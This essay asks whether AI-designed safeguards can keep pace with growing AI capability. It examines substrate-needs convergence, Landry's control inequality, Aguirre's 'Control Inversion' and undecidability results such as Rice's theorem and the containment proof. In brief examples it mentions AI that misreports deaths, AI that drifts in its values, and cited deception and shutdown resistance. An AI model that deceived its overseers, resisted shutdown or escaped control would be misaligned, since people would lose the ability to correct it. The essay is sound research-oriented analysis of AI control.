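# Whether AI-built defences can keep pace with the risks of more capable AI

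## What it would mean for defences to keep pace

One proposal in AI safety research is to have AI do much of the work of keeping powerful AI systems from causing large-scale harm. An AI that beats human engineers at most other things should also beat them at building alarms, locks, backups and checks, so safeguards should improve as AI does. Critics reply that a more capable AI also does more, reaches further and changes faster, so the amount that needs guarding grows too, and may well grow faster than the safeguards improve.

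Suppose an AI can find cures for diseases and run the factories that make them. Its owners ask it to design safeguards to keep it and similar AIs from doing harm, and it does this better than any human team could. A year later, its successor runs ten times as many factories and has invented chemical processes that the old safeguards don't cover, but it also designs new safeguards. If this continues for years, do the safeguards improve faster or slower than the risks grow?

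One practical reason to give AI this work is speed. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that AI labour may enormously speed up the building of more capable AI. If making those systems safe still depends on slow, scarce human labour, humans will probably run out of time, unless the safety work turns out to be small or developers hold capability back. Carlsmith's companion essay, *AI for AI safety* (2025), describes two feedback loops. In one, capable AI helps to make more capable AI. In the other, safe access to capable AI helps to make the next generation safe. Carlsmith proposes using the safety loop to "either outpace or restrain" the capabilities loop.

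### Where the argument took shape

The most thorough doubts about this plan come from a much smaller group. Forrest Landry, a philosopher and independent researcher, argued in the dialogue *No People as Pets* that no outside means can keep a self-sufficient AI safe for humans in the long run. Roman Yen wrote a lay summary of it, *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*. Remmelt Ellen, who calls Landry a mentor, presented the argument to AI safety researchers in June 2023 in *The Control Problem*.

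The version that drew the most useful replies was *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* (Will Petillo, 2024), posted on the forum LessWrong in March 2024. It presents Landry and Ellen's work on *Substrate Needs Convergence* as a nine-step argument. The theory holds that selection among the parts of self-sustaining machinery pushes the machinery to serve its own physical needs, until Earth is unlivable for biological life. Ellen helped edit the post. Petillo took no side on whether the theory is true and aimed only to show that it is plausible, though some of its proponents say they can prove it.

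In the comments under *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, a user called Dakara objected to five of the nine steps and proposed many-layered security designs that a superintelligence could build around itself. Landry replied at length, and the exchange continued into 2025. The debate was never well known, and the forum's topic page, *Limits to Control*, lists the post at only 16 points. But the two sides engaged with each other's reasoning step by step, which is rarer than it should be on this subject.

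According to *AI Safety Camp 10 Outputs*, a team led by Ellen and supervised by Landry has since set out to formalise part of the case. AI Safety Camp is a programme that groups volunteers into research projects. The announcement of the *Limits to Control Workshop* (2025), planned for June of that year at the University of Louisville, listed Landry, Roman Yampolskiy and Anders Sandberg among the participants. Yampolskiy has written several works on whether anyone can control AI. Sandberg's talk on the theoretical limits to control was subtitled "Do any of them actually tell us anything?"

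### The terms

*Capability* covers how wide a range of tasks an AI can do, how well it does them, and how much they affect the world. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins better than any chemist has high but narrow capability. The AI in the factories has broad capability, and its mistakes end up in the products the factories ship.

A *superintelligence* is an AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly every task and able to shape world events. An example would be an AI that could plan and run the world's entire supply of medicines and outthink every drug company and health ministry. Petillo's definition adds that such an AI can maintain itself. It would still be bound by physics, so it could not build a perpetual motion machine or travel faster than light. Neither side in the dispute needs to assume that it is omnipotent, although each has at times suspected the other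 of doing so.

*Control* means keeping a system's effects within a chosen set of outcomes by sensing, predicting and correcting. *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* (2019) uses the usual example, a thermostat, for the easy end of the scale: a person sets a temperature, and the device restores it whenever the room departs from it. *Limits to Control* gives a more formal definition, in which system A controls system B when A can influence B to reach A's desired states out of all possible states. According to the same page, an AI that runs without human help has to detect the effects of its actions, model them, simulate what will follow, measure how far the result is from its goal, and then correct the difference in the world. A fault at an early stage spoils the later ones. For example, a thermostat with its sensor beside the oven leaves the rest of the house cold, even if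 the device itself works correctly.

This definition covers people controlling an AI, one AI controlling another, and an AI controlling its own parts, so it does not require a human controller. Much of the dispute concerns AIs controlling their own parts.

The *control burden* is everything about an AI and its effects that has to stay in check to keep people safe. A thermostat on its own has a burden of roughly one number. The factory AI's burden includes the pressure in its reactors, the waste in the river, the orders it places with suppliers, the software it writes for its own use, and whatever farmers and rival firms do in response. Petillo, replying to Dakara under *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, pictures an environment, a far smaller AI inside it, and a control system far smaller than the AI. That control system has to keep in check both the AI and its effects on the environment.

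Incomplete defences can still be enough. Ellen describes every method of control as incomplete, so the question is whether the control that is possible exceeds the control that is necessary. A thermostat responds to almost nothing about a house but still keeps it warm, because that takes little control. Judging a defence therefore requires knowing what it leaves out and whether that could kill anyone.

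A *defensive system* is any arrangement that prevents, detects, limits or repairs harm. The ones discussed here are designed or run by an AI. In one of the factories, a valve that stays shut above a certain pressure prevents an accident, a gas sensor detects one, a sealed room limits it, and a stock of antidote repairs some of the damage. All four are equipment that somebody has to maintain.

An *aligned AI* tries to achieve what its makers or humanity want. If told to reduce deaths from malaria, an aligned AI tries to stop people dying of it, while a misaligned one might get clinics to record the deaths under another cause.

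### Being aligned and staying aligned

Alignment in this sense describes what an AI aims at now and does not guarantee what it will aim at later. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* lists four things that the usual account of alignment requires. Developers must be able to reliably give an AI its goals. They must know how to choose goals whose results they would accept, and those goals must be acceptable to humanity as a whole, not just to the developers. People must then use the safe systems, without reckless or malevolent actors overtaking them with unsafe ones. The theory that Petillo summarises adds a fifth requirement, that initially safe systems remain safe at large scale and over the long term.

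An AI that keeps learning can undergo *value drift*, a gradual and unintended change in what it aims at. Suppose the factory AI begins with a real concern for patients. Every year it retrains on the factories' records, where output figures appear on every page but injuries to patients hardly appear at all. Nobody tampers with it, and no single update looks wrong. After ten updates, it still mentions patients in its plans but no longer gives up much output for their sake.

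To prevent such drift, the AI or someone else has to keep comparing the AI's behaviour with its intended purpose, and Ellen concludes that any method of alignment has to work as a control loop in practice. If that is right, whatever limits control also limits alignment. The organisers of the *Limits to Control Workshop* summarised this as "Even alignment relies on control." This is a strong claim because it implies that nobody could get an AI's values right once and then leave them alone. At least one commenter on Ellen's essay thought that a good enough first AI could manage something close to that.

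In the comments on Petillo's post, Ellen traced one long misunderstanding to two meanings of "aligned". In the first, an aligned AI directs itself towards goals that people have specified, in the settings where it operates. In the second, it acts with comprehensive care for everything that the people around it and their descendants need to live, wherever they are. By Ellen's account, Landry accepts that developers could build in the first kind of alignment at the start but holds that the second is physically impossible. The first is also the ordinary meaning and the easier one to satisfy. Petillo's post assumes an AI that would not kill everyone if the theory were false. This assumption sets aside the familiar dangers so that the post can consider separately whether alignment would last, and it does not predict that anyone will build such an AI.

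*Limits to Control* defines "long term" as forever in theory and hundreds of years in practice. A defence might easily meet the second standard without meeting the first.

### An AI's own dangers and the dangers from other AIs

Two different jobs go under the name of defence here, and arguments often slide from one to the other.

The first job is for an AI to contain the dangers created by its own existence. These include value drift and side effects, which are unintended harms from its actions. The factory AI may aim to keep every patient alive and still release a solvent that turns out twenty years later to damage the soil. Better intentions would not have prevented this, because the AI did not know the solvent was harmful.

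In the second job, an AI protects people from other AIs and from whoever uses them. For example, a stranger might use another company's model to design a toxin, and the factory AI would have to spot the suspicious orders for ingredients and get an antidote out in time. The defending AI's own values may be perfect, but other people may lack caution. Carlsmith notes that even if one actor is adequately cautious and good at judging risk, another might not be. Petillo's list also separates the two jobs. Its fourth requirement covers unsafe rivals overtaking safe systems, and its fifth covers safe systems turning unsafe.

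Success at guarding against outsiders is poor evidence that an AI can guard against itself, and the reverse is also true. An AI that stops every intruder on its network has not shown how it would deal with the solvent. When an AI guards against itself, as it gets better at guarding, it also becomes more capable and more active, so there is more to guard against. When it guards against outsiders, it may pull far ahead of them, or they may catch up by copying its methods. The outcome depends on who has which AI, and on whether attack or defence is easier in the field concerned. The two jobs can also conflict. To catch every toxin, an AI would need sensors in every laboratory and a say over every order, and it would then also have to guard against harm from its own use of that access.

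### Three standards for keeping pace

People who agree on all of this can still disagree about whether defences keep pace, because they hold the defences to different standards.

The *absolute standard* is that no catastrophe ever happens. The standard depends on what counts as a catastrophe, and *Limits to Control* sets a low bar for safety, requiring only that the conditions an AI's operations bring about stay within the range humans need to survive. A world where people survive but have no say in anything could meet that bar. But the standard is also extremely demanding if "long term" means for ever, because any fixed yearly chance of disaster, no matter how small, rules out a guarantee.

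The *trend standard* requires risk to fall as capability grows. Of these standards, it is closest to the everyday sense of keeping pace and to Carlsmith's picture of one loop outrunning another. For dangers from an AI itself, the relevant capability is that AI's own. For dangers from outside, the capability of everyone else's AIs also counts, so a defender can improve every year and still face more risk.

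The *comparative standard* requires only that people face less risk with the AI than without it. Dakara relied on it in the opening comment under *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, arguing that even if every premise held and the AI eventually destroyed all life, this might happen later than humanity would have died out on its own. The comparison depends heavily on what one assumes would happen without the AI. Dakara assumed that people would decide to stop building superintelligence. If one careful company stopped while its competitors carried on, the world would be a good deal more dangerous, and an AI could improve on it much more easily.

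A defence can meet one of these standards and fail another, as some invented figures show. Suppose that without the AI, the chance of a catastrophe from any source is 10 in 1,000 each year. The factory AI sets up a worldwide watch for new diseases, testing sewage and screening DNA orders, and the chance falls to 2 in 1,000, including any risk from the AI itself. Its more capable successor runs a better watch but operates on a scale that brings new dangers, and the chance rises to 4 in 1,000. The defence meets the comparative standard with both versions, because the risk stays below 10 in 1,000. It fails the trend standard, because the risk doubled as capability grew, and it fails the absolute standard in both years. If the first version had instead raised the risk to 30 in 1,000 and the successor had lowered it to 20, the defence would meet the trend standard but fail the comparative one,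 because people would have been safer without either AI.

The choice of standard matters for policy. Petillo argues that if safety is easy, governments should leave the market alone; if it is hard but possible, people should look for solutions and perhaps slow development to allow time for this; and if it is impossible or unreasonably hard, the effort should go into stopping progress towards superintelligence altogether. Failing the absolute standard is a weak reason for stopping, because a world without powerful AI still has wars and pandemics and so fails it too. Failing the comparative standard, measured against a world in which everybody stops, would be a very strong reason. If only the trend is bad, that supports halting at some level of capability, though it is hard to know which.

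## The argument that control falls behind capability

Landry holds that a superintelligence would fail even the comparative standard. In the exchange with Dakara, Landry wrote that humanity will eventually fare worse if it builds one than if it doesn't, whether or not the AI starts out aligned. Landry bases this claim on the theory of substrate-needs convergence. Petillo's outline of the theory is the easiest version to test, because a critic can object to it at nine separate points.

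### The nine steps

In *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* the steps run roughly as follows.

1. No system, however intelligent, can completely sense, model, simulate, evaluate and act on the world around it.
2. Machinery that repairs, upgrades or copies itself has effects that even a superintelligence cannot foresee.
3. Because of these effects, some of the AI's new parts will favour growth more than the AI intended.
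4. Evolutionary selection favours such parts over parts that serve the AI's original goals.
5. To protect the goal-serving parts against this constant pressure, the AI would need more control than any system of any type can have.
6. Over time, parts that serve their own needs as efficiently as possible replace the rest.
7. The physical needs of silicon-based machines and carbon-based life are incompatible.
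8. Self-sustaining machines have a competitive advantage over living things.
9. The AI therefore gives in to the pressure to expand, and in the long run it destroys all biological life as a side effect, whatever values its engineers gave it.

Selection in this sense requires neither genes nor intent. Suppose the factory AI runs thousands of small programs that order spare parts for its machines. Through some quirk of training, one program orders slightly too many, and its machines break down less often. When the AI opens a new plant, it copies the programs from the plants with the fewest breakdowns, so the over-ordering spreads. After many new plants, much of the AI's steel goes into keeping its own machinery running, although neither the AI nor anyone else chose this. Petillo lists other sources of variation, including bits flipped by cosmic rays, code the AI learns from new inputs, and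 new connections between existing parts.

Petillo treats the AI as a population of parts, so the argument applies equally to one AI or many, and to AI that arrives quickly or slowly. The argument requires machinery that can keep itself going without people. In a later reply on LessWrong (*All of WillPetillo's Comments + Replies*), Petillo says the real trouble starts when the machines' supply loop fully closes. As long as people run the mines and the chip plants, they can still refuse to supply the machines, and the theory makes no prediction about that period.

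Petillo calls step 7 uncontroversial, noting that making silicon wafers takes temperatures and chemicals that would kill a person. Engineers have kept those conditions inside chip plants for decades. They would threaten the whole planet only if the plants expanded without limit, so the incompatibility does little harm unless control has already failed. Petillo expects no limit because self-sufficient machines, unlike humans, would not depend on the living world or suffer when they damage it, and so would have no pressure to stop. One proponent in the comments granted that the theory would hardly apply to bioengineered creatures doing the same work as an AI.

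### Why step 5 is the crux

Both sides agree that the argument depends mostly on step 5. One reader suggested it was the main crux, and Ellen agreed. A critic objected that small errors need not build up, because people already run complicated systems with very low failure rates. The critic added that the rest of the argument does not hold without a failure of self-control, and Petillo accepted this point.

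Petillo describes the gap between the control an AI needs and the control it can have as a difference in kind, which would mean that no amount of extra intelligence could close it. In support, Petillo cites chaos, in which tiny errors in a model grow until its forecasts are useless, and Landry cites a theorem about what programs can work out about other programs. But Petillo also writes that "Proving this assertion is beyond the scope of this post", and *The Control Problem* leaves out formal reasoning for brevity. When a reader asked for a link to the proof, Ellen asked whether the reader would recognise a proof in an unfamiliar notation, and pleaded for patience. Unfamiliar proofs can take a long time to check, but without a proof to check, step 5 is a conjecture, and outsiders can judge only the informal reasons for it.

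Ellen's main reason is that selection can act on more effects than the AI can control. Selection can act on anything a part does that helps the part persist or multiply, even if nobody has noticed it, while the AI can control only the effects it can detect and correct. Some effects will therefore escape control and still spread. In the spare parts example, the AI tracks breakdowns but has never tracked how much steel its own upkeep consumes.

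This isn't enough to establish step 5, which requires more than step 1's claim that some effects escape control. Some of those effects must also be deadly, and selection must make the deadly ones overwhelming before the AI can notice them and respond. Yet effects often get easier to notice as they spread. Nobody would notice over-ordering at one plant, but over-ordering at ten thousand plants would move the price of steel. Step 5 is most believable for harms that stay hidden until late, as the solvent in the soil did.

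*Limits to Control* defines its terms in a way that makes the conclusion easier to reach than it looks. It counts a tendency in an AI as insufficiently controllable if some of the states the AI's parts explore are both unsafe and beyond at least one fundamental limit to control. One such danger is enough, however improbable or slow to develop. If the theory's proponents proved that such a danger exists, defences would fail the absolute standard. To apply the trend standard or the comparative one, they would still have to show how likely the danger is.

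Ellen also argues that more intelligence requires more components to process information, and that the possible interactions between components grow much faster than the number of components. Ten parts form 45 pairs and a hundred parts form 4,950, so ten times the parts means 110 times the pairs, before counting larger groups. This is the best argument that the work of controlling an AI grows faster than the ability to do it. However, engineers can limit these interactions by design. If they sort the hundred parts into ten sealed groups of ten and allow one link between each pair of groups, 495 connections remain, a tenth of the original number. Counting possible pairs does not settle whether an AI could keep its parts this separate while they learn and change, which remains an open question.

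Another defender of the theory answered the critic with the case of Boeing. Controls tightened after two of its 737 Max aircraft crashed, yet a door panel still blew off another Max in flight. The defender argued that control fails where nobody thought to look, and that adding more checks does not reveal which neglected details matter. This is hard to fault as a description of engineering disasters, but flying also became far safer over the same decades in which aircraft became far more complicated, because engineers learned from each accident. The defender replied to this sort of point that an aircraft stays the same while engineers study it, whereas a superintelligence keeps learning, so the number of unknown factors may never fall.

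### Cancer and the immune system

Petillo compares the parts of a superintelligence that act against its goals to cells that turn cancerous. The immune system suppresses most of these cells, but some resist and kill the host. A superintelligence would likewise suppress many of its opposing parts, but some might protect themselves well enough to persist.

Petillo then leaves open whether an AI would do better or worse at this than a body does. An AI might do better because it is intelligent and could redesign itself in response to a forecast, which an immune system cannot do. But it might do worse because it is larger and more complex, and because parts that favour growth could help the whole AI survive. Petillo treats this as a question about how likely the theory is, which is outside the post's scope.

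The comparison with cancer fails because wayward parts may help the whole, and this strengthens the theory. A tumour weakens the body it grows in, so evolution has favoured bodies that suppress tumours. The over-ordering program, however, makes its plant more reliable, so an AI that judged its parts by their performance would promote the program, and rivals without it would fall behind. Petillo's other comparison, with *Toxoplasma*, a parasite that spreads by altering its host's behaviour, is closer if one imagines a host that benefits from the infection.

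Biology gives less support to the idea that size alone defeats control. An elephant has many times more cells than a person, any of which could become cancerous, but elephants get cancer much less often than their cell counts would predict, an example of what biologists call Peto's paradox. Elephants carry extra copies of a gene that stops damaged cells from multiplying, so in their case cancer suppression improved as they evolved larger bodies. However, that took millions of years and the deaths of animals whose defences failed, and nobody could run a similar trial with an AI whose failure would kill everyone.

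### Landry's inequality

In the replies to Dakara, Landry recast the problem as a race in which the power of the control system must grow faster than the power of the AI it controls. Because the control system is also powerful machinery, its own mistakes become more dangerous as it grows. Landry also claimed that above a certain level of complexity, control becomes impossible no matter how fast the control system has grown.

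If control grows more slowly than the burden, the burden eventually overtakes it, but the inequality doesn't determine when. Suppose the control available starts at 100 units and gains 2 a year, while the burden starts at 10 and gains 3. The burden would catch up after 90 years, but it never would if people or the AI itself halted the burden's growth in year 50.

A control system also does not obviously need more power than the thing it controls. A driver steers a forty-tonne lorry with one hand, and a small motor can close a valve on a high-pressure steam pipe. A controller needs to distinguish the situations that call for different responses and have a suitable response to each. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), which draws on cybernetics and control theory, ties control to setting and reaching goals rather than to power over something else. Landry's inequality makes more sense if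 "power" means this ability to distinguish situations and respond. A more capable AI creates more kinds of situation, so its controller needs a larger repertoire, but this does not show that the repertoire cannot keep up.

It matters a good deal how powerful a control system must be relative to the AI it guards, because the control system needs guarding too. If each guard can be a tenth as powerful as what it guards, an AI of 100 units needs a guard of 10, which needs a guard of 1, and the total never exceeds about 111. If each guard must be more powerful than what it guards, the total grows without end and the project is hopeless. Landry assumes something like the second case but gives no measurement to support it.

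### A bomb that contains its own explosion

Landry illustrated the inequality by asking whether a nuclear bomb exploding in the middle of a city could contain all the effects of the explosion simply because it "wants to" and is "aligned". It could not, because it releases nearly all its energy in about a millionth of a second and cannot steer it. It also destroys itself, so nothing is left to make corrections. The example shows that good intentions are not enough. But it assumes the point in dispute, because people design bombs to release their power all at once and in every direction.

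The same kind of energy is far easier to manage when it is released slowly, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* gives a nuclear power plant as a setting where physical control might work very well. Much therefore depends on how fast an AI's power takes effect and whether the AI can direct it beforehand. The factory AI can test a new solvent on one field before shipping it to a thousand, but it can't do the same with an effect that it sets off everywhere at once.

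In some cases, a bomb's own force has even helped to contain the explosion. *The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions* (1989), by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, explains how this happens in underground tests. The blast opens a cavity and drives the surrounding rock outwards until the rock's resistance stops it. The rock then springs back and locks around the cavity like the stones of an arch. According to the report, this "containment cage" is stronger than the pressure inside, closes any fractures that have begun and prevents new ones.

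This containment depended on people, who chose the depth and the rock and plugged the shaft, and they sometimes chose badly. Radioactive material escaped from the Baneberry test, and the chapter *Containing Underground Nuclear Explosions* names weak, waterlogged clay as a likely factor. Planners afterwards avoided sites with a lot of this clay. So a dangerous power can help to restrain itself if somebody understands the surroundings before releasing it. Landry could fairly answer that the planners learned about the clay from a failure, and could use the lesson only because they survived it.

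### Petillo's formula

A comment in the same thread condenses the dispute into one line:

$$y = x^a - x^b$$

Here *x* is the AI's capability and *y* is its effect on the world, where positive values are good. The exponent *a* is the rate at which the power of the control system grows with capability, and *b* is the rate at which the control burden grows. WillPetillo, who posted the formula in a comment, set aside people who misuse AI out of malice or carelessness. Petillo added that the writing on control theory behind these claims had been too complex to follow at the time.

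If *b* is larger than *a*, the burden outgrows control. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 1.5, an AI of capability 0.5 has an effect of 0.5 − 0.35, or about 0.15. At capability 1 the two terms cancel. At capability 4 the effect is 4 − 8 = −4, and it keeps falling as capability rises. Petillo concludes that AI does good only while its capability *x* is below 1, when it would be too weak to hold the world on a safe course.

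The formula helps to state the disagreement but does little to settle it. Capability has no natural unit, so a capability below 1 is not necessarily weak. Capability 1 might be a pocket calculator or an AI that could end every infectious disease. The formula breaks even at exactly 1, whatever the exponents are, only because Petillo put no constants in it. If each unit of capability brought ten times as much control at the outset, the formula would be *y* = 10*x*ᵃ − *x*ᵇ. With the same exponents, the break-even point would move from 1 to 100, and the AI would do the most good at a capability of about 44.

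| Capability *x* | *a* = 1, *b* = 1.5 | The same, with control × 10 | *a* = 1.5, *b* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 4.65 | −0.15 |
| 1 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 4 | −4 | 32 | 4 |
| 100 | −900 | 0 | 900 |

The break-even point is also extremely sensitive to the gap between the exponents. If *b* is 1.1 instead of 1.5, with the constant still at 10, the point rises to a capability of ten billion. Someone could therefore prove that the burden outgrows control and still not know whether it will overtake control with next year's AI or only at a level of capability that no AI will ever reach.

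The last column swaps the exponents, so that control outgrows the burden. The AI then does harm while it is weak and good once it is strong, which is roughly what Dakara expects of a superintelligence that builds its own security. Developers should stop early if the burden grows faster, but if control grows faster, stopping halfway could leave the world with the most dangerous version. The exponents can also change, since an AI that learned to do safety research could raise *a* partway along.

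A more basic problem is that the subtraction lets a large enough good make up for any harm, which works for injuries and money but not for a disaster that ends everything. Suppose an AI does 1 unit of good a year, with a hazard rate of 1% (the chance of catastrophe in a given year, if none has happened yet). A stronger version does 2 units a year, with a hazard rate of 4%. If the catastrophe counts as a loss of 10 units, the stronger version looks better in any single year, at 1.6 units against 0.9. But the average wait for the catastrophe drops from 100 years to 25, so the total good expected before it falls from 100 units to 50. The chance of getting through a century without catastrophe falls from 37% to less than 2%. It makes more sense to read *y* as a safety margin, the control available minus the control required, and to ask how the hazard rate depends on that margin.

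### The two premises

Petillo draws two factual claims from the formula: that the burden outgrows control, and that an AI weak enough to be safe cannot do anything big enough to avert disaster, such as stopping other people from building dangerous AI. A single action of that kind is called a *pivotal act*. Both claims must be true for AI to have nothing to offer as a defender.

Petillo also sorts the replies by which claim they are meant to rebut. Some people use thought experiments about powerful security systems to dispute the claim that the burden outgrows control. This group includes Dakara's suggestion that a superintelligence could surround itself with a hundred defensive layers, or ten thousand, and Carlsmith's hope that safety work can outpace the growth of capability. Others dispute the claim that a safe AI must be too weak to help, by imagining an AI that limits its own actions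 while still holding off outside dangers. Dakara also proposed this kind of AI, which would accept Landry's argument and then stop improving itself or make itself simpler.

The claim about weak AI has had much less scrutiny than the claim about control, and it fits poorly with the conclusion that people should stop building superintelligence. Anyone who thinks a worldwide halt is achievable already believes that people can avert the disaster without a superintelligence. A modest AI that helped inspectors check compliance would presumably make the halt easier. The claim is more convincing if no halt is possible and a defender has to restrain determined rivals who have stronger systems. Even then, a weak AI would not necessarily be safe. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* argues that individuals and groups can lose some control to AI far below the level of superintelligence.

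### Aguirre's "Control Inversion"

Anthony Aguirre (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from quite different premises. In *Control Inversion*, he argues that humans could not keep meaningful control of a superintelligence and that it would absorb power instead of granting it to them. Aguirre directs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI. The institute reported in *FLI newsletter November 2025* that the study had left him "more convinced than ever" of this.

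Aguirre defines meaningful human control as people's ability to understand the AI, change its goals, set bounds on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. Aguirre then gives three reasons why people would lose these abilities. First, trying to control the AI puts people in a contest with something faster and better at strategy than they are. Second, even a perfectly aligned superintelligence would think too fast and too deeply for people to supervise it meaningfully. Third, companies and countries that are racing one another have strong incentives to delegate more decisions to AI and check them less.

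To explain the problem of speed, Aguirre imagines a human chief executive whose company runs fifty times faster than they do. While the executive sleeps for eight hours, the company gets through 400 hours of work, or ten ordinary working weeks. Clark (2025), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, explains in the newsletter *Import AI 435* that the well-meaning staff cannot wait for every answer, so they find ways to route decisions around the executive. Clark found this "quite persuasive". In the story, the executive ends up with little say without anyone having to be disloyal or drift from the company's purpose.

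Landry and Aguirre discuss different controllers. Landry asks whether a superintelligence can control its own parts, and the answer depends on selection over many generations of machinery. Aguirre asks whether people can control a superintelligence, and that argument does not depend on evolution. People could lose control within years, and everyone might survive. Aguirre's argument would not be affected if step 5 were false, so the agreement between them is not evidence for step 5. Nor is the evidence Aguirre cites from existing AI systems, such as deception and resistance to shutdown. It suggests that people may face an unwilling AI, whereas Landry's concern is an AI that is willing to restrain its own parts but can't.

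The story of the slow executive leaves out the possibility of hiring deputies who work at the company's speed. Other AIs might fill that role, if people could trust them and if they could keep up with the AI they were watching. Unlike Landry, Aguirre does not rule out success in principle, and allows that people might reach a controlled superintelligence through formally verified systems, meaning systems with mathematical proofs that they meet their specifications, if developers took extreme care and expanded capability gradually. Aguirre thinks this would require a near-complete reversal of how developers now work.

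## What theorems about prediction and control establish

Step 5 requires a limit on control that no amount of intelligence could remove. To show that one exists, its defenders cite theorems about computer programs, the unpredictability of chaotic systems, and two results from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. The mathematics is sound in each case. The dispute is over whether its assumptions hold for an AI that people design, and whether a limit on perfect control matters to people who need only enough control to stay safe.

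### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice's theorem of 1953 applies to any property of a program's input-output behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as never printing the letter X. It shows that no algorithm can correctly determine from the code, in finite time and for every program, whether the program has that property. If safety were defined precisely by which outputs follow which inputs, no algorithm could decide for every program whether it was safe.

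In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 181*, a podcast interview, Landry explains Rice's theorem using the example of a message from an alien civilisation. The recipients want to know before reading the message whether it will harm them, but no general method can determine this. Landry adds that every stage of control, from sensing to correction, has its own barrier, and that Rice's theorem is only one of them.

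In a reply to Dakara, Landry made the stronger claim that no program can even approximately determine, in a relevant time, whether an arbitrary other program has a given property. Rice's theorem does not establish this. *Rice's Theorem*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, notes that a checker may still work for a large class of programs, though it must sometimes fail outside that class. A time limit also changes the problem. Although no method can decide for every program whether it ever halts, running a program for five steps shows whether it halts within five steps.

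Landry also treats an artificial general intelligence as the general case of a program, because nobody can predict what it will learn. In *Fundamental Controllability Limits*, Ellen builds this into the definition: a general AI can modify itself in ways nobody can rule out, so its underlying algorithm is "effectively arbitrary". But "general" has two meanings here: able to handle every kind of task, and standing for any possible program. An AI may be general in the first sense and still be one particular program, about which people may be able to prove a good deal.

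Rice's theorem also doesn't depend on how capable a program is. It rules out a perfect checker for the programs of the 1950s as well as for those of a superintelligence, so it cannot by itself show that control falls further behind as AI improves.

### The containment argument

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, a paper that appeared in a journal in 2021, apply the same mathematics to containment. Suppose a procedure called Harm could take any program and its input and always answer correctly whether running the program would harm people. Now take some other program *T* with input *I*, and write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs *T* on *I* in isolation and then does something harmful. HaltHarm reaches the harmful part only if *T* finishes, so

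$$\text{Harm}(\text{HaltHarm}, (T, I)) = \text{true} \iff T \text{ halts on } I$$

The procedure would therefore determine whether any given program halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this, so Harm cannot exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues apply the result to a superintelligence by assuming that such a system must be able to run any program, on input as complex as the state of the world. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge disputed this assumption in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). Designers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines, and the problems people want solved are not arbitrary either. A person with pencil and paper could also, in principle, carry out any program, but people choose what to compute for reasons that others can often guess.

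The proof also doesn't cover a guard that stops some harmless programs, because the paper defines containment as stopping a program when there is reason to predict harm and allowing it otherwise. The factory AI's guard could refuse every new chemical process that it cannot show to be safe. Patients would lose some good medicines, but no theorem shows that such a guard is impossible.

The paper's example is the "busy beaver", the program that writes the most symbols before halting among all programs of a given tiny size. No algorithm can identify busy beavers in general. In 2016, about 40 programs with five internal states were still unresolved. An online collaboration settled all of them in 2024 with a computer-checked proof. This shows that people can completely answer an undecidable question for a limited class of programs, but doing so took decades, and those programs are far simpler than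 any AI.

Alfonseca and colleagues concede that people run billions of programs without proof that none will start a nuclear war, and that they are right to feel safe doing so. They doubt that this "practical safety" extends to a superintelligence, but add that computability theory can't settle whether it does. The limit they prove applies to the absolute standard, under which one AI must guarantee that another carries no catastrophic risk at all.

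Researchers use Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem in much the same way. In any consistent system of axioms that a computer can list and that includes ordinary arithmetic, some statements have neither a proof nor a disproof. In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) combine the theorem with Turing's result to argue that perfect alignment is unattainable, and propose letting AIs with different aims hold one another in check. In ten staged debates, openly available models changed their opinions under provocation more often than commercial ones, which is weak evidence that such AIs would stop one another from doing harm. Gödel's theorem leaves open the possibility that some safe AIs have no proof of their safety, and developers who insisted on a proof would have to do without any such AIs.

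### Building only what one can prove

CSER points out that no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but particular statements, such as Pythagoras's theorem, can still be proved. Programmers are in a similar position, because they develop software along with an understanding of why it does what they want, as a commenter under *Design, Implement and Verify* puts it. They seldom pick a program at random and then ask whether it works. Some programming languages enforce part of this through automatic checks. A commenter under *Rice’s Theorem says that AIs can’t determine much* gives the example of Coq and Idris, where any program that passes the checks will halt.

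Suppose a learned program in one of the factories proposes a pressure for a reactor, and nobody understands how it arrives at its numbers. The designers add fixed rules around it. If the program hasn't answered within a second, the system orders 3 bar. The system also lowers any answer above 8 bar to 8 and raises any answer below 1 bar to 1. Anyone can then prove, without examining the learned program, that the system will only order pressures between 1 and 8 bar.

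*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a general proposal. Developers would start from a few operations with proven properties and combine them only in ways that preserve those properties, which yields infinitely many AIs that provably have them. One such design runs every output past a "judge" function and replaces anything the judge rejects with a harmless default. The judge can assess an output only once the AI has produced it, so the AI must always halt. A step counter can ensure this, as can a penalty that grows as the AI runs until stopping is its best option.

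The proposal has serious limits, and Melo and colleagues acknowledge most of them. Halting makes it decidable whether an AI is aligned, but it doesn't make the AI aligned, and deciding can still take too long to be practical. An AI that reads only 100 bits has 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, and a computer testing a billion of them a second would need about 40 trillion years. The filter avoids that search, but somebody has to define harm in order to write the judge. The pressure rules prove what the system orders, but not that the valve will respond or that 8 bar is safe. A judge of single outputs also doesn't protect against harmful sequences. It could approve each delivery of the factory's solvent, even though the soil would be ruined after twenty years.

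*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues that exhaustive search can settle whether one fixed, finite machine is safe, but no algorithm can do this for all possible finite machines, and an AI that rebuilds itself might become any of them. Like Rice's theorem, this result concerns every possible program, but it also covers finite hardware. It applies to an AI with unlimited freedom to redesign itself, and much less to one whose builders restrict the designs it may adopt.

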